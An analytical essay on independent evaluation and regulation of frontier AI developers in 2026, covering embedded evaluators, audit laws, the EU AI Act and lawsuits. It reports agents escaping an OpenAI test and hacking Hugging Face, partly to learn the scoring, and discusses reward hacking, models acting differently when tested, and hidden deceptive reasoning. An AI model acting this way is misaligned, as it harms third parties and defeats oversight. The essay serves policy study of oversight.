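For several years outside evaluators have tested models as a partial check on the companies' own reports. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests going back to those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR two versions of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, one of them without the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.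 But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its results that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Tests of this kind can show what a model is able to do, but they show little about how the company uses it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that developers now have their strongest models write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Inside the company, a model may have fewer restrictions than the public version and have access to important systems. The danger then depends on what the model can reach and who is watching it, which an evaluator can't learn by sending it questions from outside. The reviewers of the Kansas laboratory similarly warned that an assessment would hold only if people ran the building as the assessors had assumed.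 Outside tests usually take place shortly before a public release, so outsiders may never test a model that the company keeps for itself.

Outside tests can also miss problems that arise in training. Developers improve their models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another AI model, rewards the results. If the grader is easy to fool, training can reward cheating. Partway through training, a model may also begin to write out thoughts about deceiving its developers, then later stop writing them down. The final version could then look the same as a model that never had the problem. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under test in 2 per cent of cases, and in over 20 per cent after further training. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. An evaluator who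 saw only the final version would not know which part of the training had caused the increase.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of the AI activity it meant to monitor goes unmonitored, but its main monitoring did not cover these tests. Such a percentage can be accurate and still mislead, because it measures how much activity the company monitors, not how dangerous the unmonitored activity is.

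OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on site for six days, four more than they had planned. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to find out how the test would be scored. Charnock and colleagues connect this with earlier research that found an OpenAI model released in 2025 became more concerned with rewards as training went on. This finding was important to outsiders because it suggested that the cause lay partly in how OpenAI trained its models, not only in a faulty test environment.

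The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and they estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. When they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and requested more, they received a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had posted on a shared board. Reading one message every ten seconds would take a person over a year and a half of full-time work, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

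The public got an account of the intrusion written by someone other than OpenAI, but it relied largely on evidence that OpenAI had selected. It also came after the harm, like the inquiries into Challenger and Fukushima. Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests, and news reports in August described one at Meta.

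### From a three-week pilot to a pledge

The first embedded evaluation had taken place that March. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own agents, and METR reported several new ones. One would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of how Anthropic's systems worked. This is good evidence that access helps, since a skilled evaluator outside the company would probably have missed it.

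At about the same time, METR tried a broader approach, assessing each company as a whole instead of waiting for it to release a model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR and answered detailed questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies decided which confidential details could appear in the public one.

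In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access to the company, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies had their own reasons to agree. Evaluators who find a weakness early can save a developer from an expensive incident, and OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face intrusion had caused great cost and delay to its research. Evaluators who use company laptops in company offices are also less likely to leak secrets than those who connect from elsewhere.

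Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Similarly, the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not kill animals for food unless a federal inspector is there. The law requires banks and power plants to admit their inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had invited their evaluators.

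### What would make an evaluation credible

Most of Charnock's co-authors work at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. They identified seven questions that a company and its evaluators must settle before an evaluation begins.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of the company's own agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
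| How do they gather information? | By testing systems, interviewing staff and reading internal documents |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| What prompts extra work? | Serious incidents and major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who has to respond? | A named senior executive, then the board, and the government if those fail |

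The advice to combine documents, interviews and tests is sensible because each can correct the others. A document may describe how staff are supposed to review an alarm, an interview may reveal that they seldom have time, and a test may show that the alarm never sounds. One reason for evaluators to stay continuously is that companies change their systems so often that findings can soon be out of date. Another is that a company that decides when to invite evaluators may choose moments when it expects good news. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to think like them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should review the findings.

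To make the arrangement attractive to companies, the paper mentions that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. This is a bad idea because a company could use that clause to suppress the report that the public most needs to read.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with over 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no owners, payments or other significant business that would tie them to the companies they assess or to a favourable result. Under its conditions, companies would admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Evaluators would control their own reports, speak directly to the board, and have the same access as senior employees who do similar work. Companies could redact only within a time limit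 and only to protect a few interests, such as security and intellectual property. Evaluators would also need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding over unwelcome conclusions.

Several signatories work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in companies adopting the proposal. Others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, do not depend on its adoption. Narayanan thinks governments should disregard estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. People can therefore agree that outsiders should inspect the companies without agreeing on how large the danger is.

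Neither proposal settles what an evaluator should try to prove. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has built its work at OpenAI around specific claims. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group explains that it will look for *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. It will examine four claims:

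1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests designed to provoke subversion fail to do so.
3. No model has attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

The value of the second and third claims depends on the fourth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model attempts subversion, and evaluators search for it and find nothing. If their search would have caught nine attempts out of ten, the reader should lower that chance to about 2 per cent. If it would have caught only one in ten, the chance is still about 18 per cent. An evaluator who reports finding no subversion therefore tells readers very little without also estimating how likely the search was to detect it. Breaking the argument into claims also gives critics specific points to challenge, as publishing the fault trees did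 for reactors.

### Who can change or delay a report

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

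A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, OpenAI had already included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense when a report would reveal an unrepaired weakness to attackers, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until the company had replaced the model.

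Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the four arrangements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
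| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm anything that rests only on staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
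| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way, and this could matter a great deal. Under such a rule, the Rogers Commission would have needed NASA's confirmation or other evidence to publish the engineers' account of the argument over Challenger's seals. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

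Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

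Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act without being forced to, but he argued that the programme did not provide the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a separate promise to the White House and did not mention Altman's. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also thought it fell far short. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI may still keep Altman's promise, because it and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

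### What METR found at Anthropic

When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In November METR published the first results of a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose AI improves the next AI might soon be moving too fast for people to check its work.

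In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said that its research was not yet going twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up factor was slightly below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

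METR also reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about danger. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Harold Lewis's group similarly could not say that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was too low, only that it was stated with too much confidence. Both reviews gave the public useful information it could not have found for itself. But METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date it concerned, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

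METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a serious reason, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress should not speed that progress up. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing, but the public received much less of the evidence than the October announcement had led people to expect.

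The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Another group might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but nobody outside can find out. Lewis's group criticized a published study, so anyone could check its criticisms against the original. METR's position is closer to that of the separate team of cleared physicists that could have checked the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. Such a team can catch mistakes, but the public has to trust its account of what it found.

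### Access, independence and consent

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Her company was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point is sound. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and learn little if it asks the wrong questions. And if only one team can run a test, readers have to rely on that team's judgement, however much data it saw.

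They therefore need to know whether the team is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

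The financial ties are weaker than the social ones. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is also working without pay, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. If the report is right, Goodfire's decision to stay separate counts in its favour, but it has a reason to keep on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day sell itself to them.

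Social ties are difficult to regulate because the people who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them tend to know one another. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A useful model is the American rule that bars some senior bank examiners, for a year afterwards, from taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. But restricting jobs doesn't remove shared assumptions. If evaluators learned to think about AI risk in the same circles as the companies' safety staff, Goldman's formula implies that their agreement with those staff is weaker evidence than it appears.

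Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Two months after he wrote, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. His complaint about the small number of evaluators is stronger. METR now has staff at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect oversight of both companies. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified for this work, and that those that do it may have to give up other research. But capacity is growing. If Apollo's six evaluators work full time for four months, they will do about 35 times as much work as METR's single evaluator did in the March pilot.

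Gyges is also right that the companies hold the power. They chose their evaluators, and nothing in the arrangements stops them from choosing others, or none, next year. Allan Mazur found that the side winning a technical controversy had to be pushed into a hearing, and AI developers that expect embarrassing results have a similar reason to stay away. Charnock and colleagues concede that a voluntary system exposes the companies that take part to bad publicity and legal trouble while protecting those that refuse. A court might order evaluators to hand over what they had learned. Evaluators don't always need a company's permission. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement. Anyone can download those models, but the downloads include no record of how the developers monitor their own agents.

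An embedded evaluator that disagrees with a company can complain to its executives or board, and can tell the public what the company would not let it see. In Bovens's terms, evaluators can question the company and pass judgement, but someone else has to impose any consequences. Such disclosures could help people with no technical training. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused it a set of records, a legislator who cannot judge whether a training run encouraged deception could still ask OpenAI why. Transluce was due to start its six weeks in early December, and Apollo's four months had only recently begun, so the public did not yet have their findings or know what OpenAI would ask them to remove.

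## Laws, pacts and lawsuits aimed at AI developers

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, which either company could withdraw. A law can force a developer to accept a check and punish it for refusing. By early December 2026, Illinois had passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers, though the audits will not begin until 2028. California had written rules for auditors but had not required anyone to hire one. The European Commission could already fine developers. Six companies had made President Trump a promise, with no penalty for breaking it.

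| Instrument | Who must be checked | By whom | Against what standard | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | The public and the state, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
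| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; developers may choose an audit | Organisations the state designates or registers | State law, and standards still to be written | SB 813 does not require publication | No penalty for going without an audit; an auditor can lose its designation |
| California's November recommendations (not law) | All AI companies | Independent testers | Baseline standards set by the state | The state would receive more incident reports | The state could order a shutdown |
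| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission itself | The code, or another way of meeting the Act | The Commission, with at most a summary for the public | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | An external auditor each company hires | The company's own controls | A committee of the company's board | Nothing |

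### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. These duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. An efficiently trained model can fall below the computing threshold however capable it is.

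The Act counts an incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An AI model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit should work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may restrict note-taking and keep documents on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departure from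 the rules, and judges whether the senior staff in charge of safety have enough authority to do the job. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The developer writes much of the standard it is held to. Its framework has to cover ten subjects, including the risks from models it uses only internally, but the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. An auditor therefore checks whether the company followed its own rules and need not assess whether those rules would make a catastrophe unlikely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments so hedged that a company could hardly break them. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

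An audit of this kind could still catch hidden waivers like those at NASA before the Challenger accident. A developer that weakens its framework must also publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so outsiders can at least see that it has done so.

It is less certain how much of the audit itself they will see. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe in general terms what it removed and why. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and may keep the redactions even if those officials ask to see the report. This is a serious flaw because officials could keep the redacted material confidential, and those who decide whether to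 sue need to read the findings most likely to justify a suit.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most kinds of incident count only if someone has been killed or injured, or a catastrophic risk has materialized. If a model escaped without injuring anyone, in an incident like the one involving Hugging Face's systems, the escape would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

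Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. The Act does not let anyone stop a model because of a bad audit. Publicity may therefore matter more than the fine, although redactions limit how much the public learns.

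The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind. Illinois lets developers comply by following a federal standard instead, provided that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's, but no such standard exists.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who would do such audits. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as able to assess the risks of an AI system. The agency must consider whether a candidate has skilled staff, handles conflicts of interest properly and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also decide when to suspend or drop an organisation, for example for misrepresenting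 its findings or having poor cybersecurity.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from that date, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. The register will come with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

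Neither California law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly imposes no such requirement, and the state's earlier law on frontier developers requires them only to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois does require audits, by auditors with "demonstrated competence", but appoints nobody to judge that competence beforehand. Its first audits are due a year before California's register has to open.

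A developer may still want an audit to help its defence in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This is a sensible balance, because companies would look for the most lenient auditor if an audit gave complete protection from lawsuits, and few would volunteer for one if it counted for nothing. But the clause applies whatever the audit found, so courts will have to ask what the auditor examined and whether the company fixed any problems.

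SB 813 requires each verification organisation to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and sources of funding. These reports could help outsiders judge the auditors, much as Goldman's cues help novices judge experts, but the law does not require a report on the developers they audited.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. SB 813 partly meets that objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where feasible and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar rules. OpenAI supported both measures and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

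### Mandatory testing and emergency shutdown

Ten weeks later Newsom published a report whose recommendations would go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report, which the Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

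Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue these proposals. They would address the main faults in the Illinois law, because developers would no longer write the standard they have to meet, and testing during training could find problems that are hidden in a finished model.

The shutdown power would be harder to use than to grant. The company's own staff, or evaluators working beside them, would probably notice an emergency first, so officials would depend on them to report it in time. Officials would then face a problem like the one in L'Aquila, where nearly all justified alarms would have proved false. An official who stops a service used by millions and then finds nothing wrong will struggle to show that the order was reasonable. The seismologists who reviewed L'Aquila recommended setting probability thresholds before a crisis. Because probabilities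 are so doubtful for AI, officials could instead agree in advance on observable triggers, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside the company or disabling its monitoring. If thieves had already copied a model, a shutdown order would not stop their copy.

### The European code and the Commission's powers

European rules cover more models than the American state laws. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

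The code requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. A developer may do without the outsiders only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if the developer searched early enough for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

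The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work on small updates, but it leaves the developer to make the first judgement of a model's safety, which outsiders were supposed to check. The exception for developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one could excuse many of them while so few organisations can do this work.

The Commission does not have to accept a developer's judgement, however. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. Developers pick their own auditors in Illinois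 and under the White House Accord, as Brookhaven's director picked the physicists who reviewed his collider.

The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, because both had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, European regulators could act on a model only after it goes on the market.

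### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that each company developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

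1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

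The accord goes beyond what several companies had promised on their own. Its second layer requires internal audit, which was missing from most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed. The accord also brought in xAI and Meta, neither of which had let in evaluators on the scale that Anthropic had.

But the accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, which is the forum in Bovens's terms. The committee's members may be independent of the managers, but they have a duty to the shareholders, who profit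 from the models and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

The accord set no dates until December. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene the board committee to review compliance.

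The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must also hire them at least a month before the standards they will apply are due, which is an odd order. This could be useful if the auditors help expose gaps in the standards early, but it could also let a company draft its standards to suit what it already knows the auditor will find.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, thinks the accord's greatest weakness is that it does not define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. Another might set a scope so narrow that the auditor never looked at the main risks, and customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of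 the whole system.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so it would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. This is a good reason to be careful about her remedy, but it does little to weaken the objection, which anyone can check against a two-page document.

*Accreditation* means that an outside body has tested an auditor's competence and impartiality. It is easiest when people already agree on what a good audit involves, as they do for financial accounts and, to some extent, cybersecurity. Nobody has a comparable procedure for testing whether a model would deceive its developers. If regulators required accreditation now, they might admit firms that are good at checking paperwork and exclude research groups such as METR, which have found real weaknesses but have less experience of formal auditing.

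The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same shortage from the developers' side. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence that Illinois requires. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of knowledge. Mixed teams are an obvious answer, since financial auditors could trace whether a warning reached the executive responsible for it, and safety researchers could test whether the monitoring would have produced a warning at all.

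Financial auditing also shows the risk of letting clients choose and pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large fees for advising it, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the same clients. The Illinois ban on financial interests doesn't clearly forbid such advisory work, and the state has no body that inspects auditors. California's agency could come closest to that role if it uses its power to drop bad auditors.

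### An industry standards body and a federal law

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. It could fill much of the gap Desai describes, because the engineers who build the models know best which tests a model can cheat on. It could also revise its standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. But its members would have reason to agree on standards they already meet. The American accountants in Porter's history wrote their own rules, and Congress put their auditing under a public board only after Enron collapsed. The body would be more credible if outsiders held enough seats to block weak standards and a regulator could enforce the rest.

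Amodei wants Congress to regulate frontier developers, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

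The waiting period is the most unusual part of the plan, and outside evaluators would struggle to finish their review within it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared 16 weeks after the date it concerned, which is longer than the longest wait Amodei suggested. Evaluators could meet the deadline only if they began work during training, which is one reason to have them inside the company already. The government would also need the power to extend the wait. Otherwise, a developer could let the time run out while the evaluators were still asking for records.

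David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He was accusing a leading company of asking for rules that would serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already admits evaluators, so a law requiring everyone to do so would burden its competitors more than Anthropic. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

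The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's, and a compulsory wait would most set back the companies with the strongest models. Congress could protect small developers with a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois. Legislators also can't tell from Amodei's motives whether the rules would reduce the danger. They can judge that better by asking who would choose the evaluators and who could overrule them, since a plan that left those choices to the developers would deserve Sacks's criticism.

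### California against OpenAI, and nonprofits against five developers

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Four days earlier, nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

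California has the easier case because the intrusion has already happened. Its lawyers need to show what OpenAI should have expected and what it could have done. The court can decide that without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI can reply that nobody had seen agents behave in quite this way. The company's earlier tests and its staff's warnings, if there were any, will matter a great deal to that defence.

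The nonprofits are asking a judge to act before a disaster happens. Opponents of the colliders asked for the same thing, and American courts dismissed their case without considering the physics. The AI companies are private and have no immunity like CERN's, but the nonprofits may struggle to show that they have the right to sue. California's main law on unfair business practices lets a court order a company to stop a practice, but a private plaintiff can sue under it only after losing money or property because of that practice. Few people can show such a loss from a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. If the case proceeds, the judge will have to decide, on evidence that experts dispute, whether the danger is great enough to justify stopping five companies' most valuable work.

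The leaders' warnings are unusual as evidence because they come from the defendants' own executives. In most of the disputes over catastrophic risk, from reactors to colliders, the people running the project said it was safe and outsiders disagreed. The executives can answer that a warning is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that they develop AI partly because they expect to do it more carefully than others would. A judge could accept that as sincere and still ask what precautions they had taken as a result.

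Even a lawsuit that fails can reveal information. Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called *discovery*. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer followed its framework, and can see what that task requires. California's lawyers can ask what OpenAI's staff knew before July, who decided that the company's main monitoring would not cover the hacking tests, and whether anyone argued that a safer test would take too long or cost too much. They can also compare the risks executives described in public with those they discussed in private. OpenAI does not have to confirm testimony, whereas Apollo Research's evaluators may need its confirmation before they publish what staff tell them.

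The L'Aquila trial exposed the official plan to reassure the public, but the case took more than five years, long enough for an AI developer to release dozens of models. Judges also often let companies keep trade secrets under seal, and a settlement could end a lawsuit against a developer before the public saw much of the evidence.

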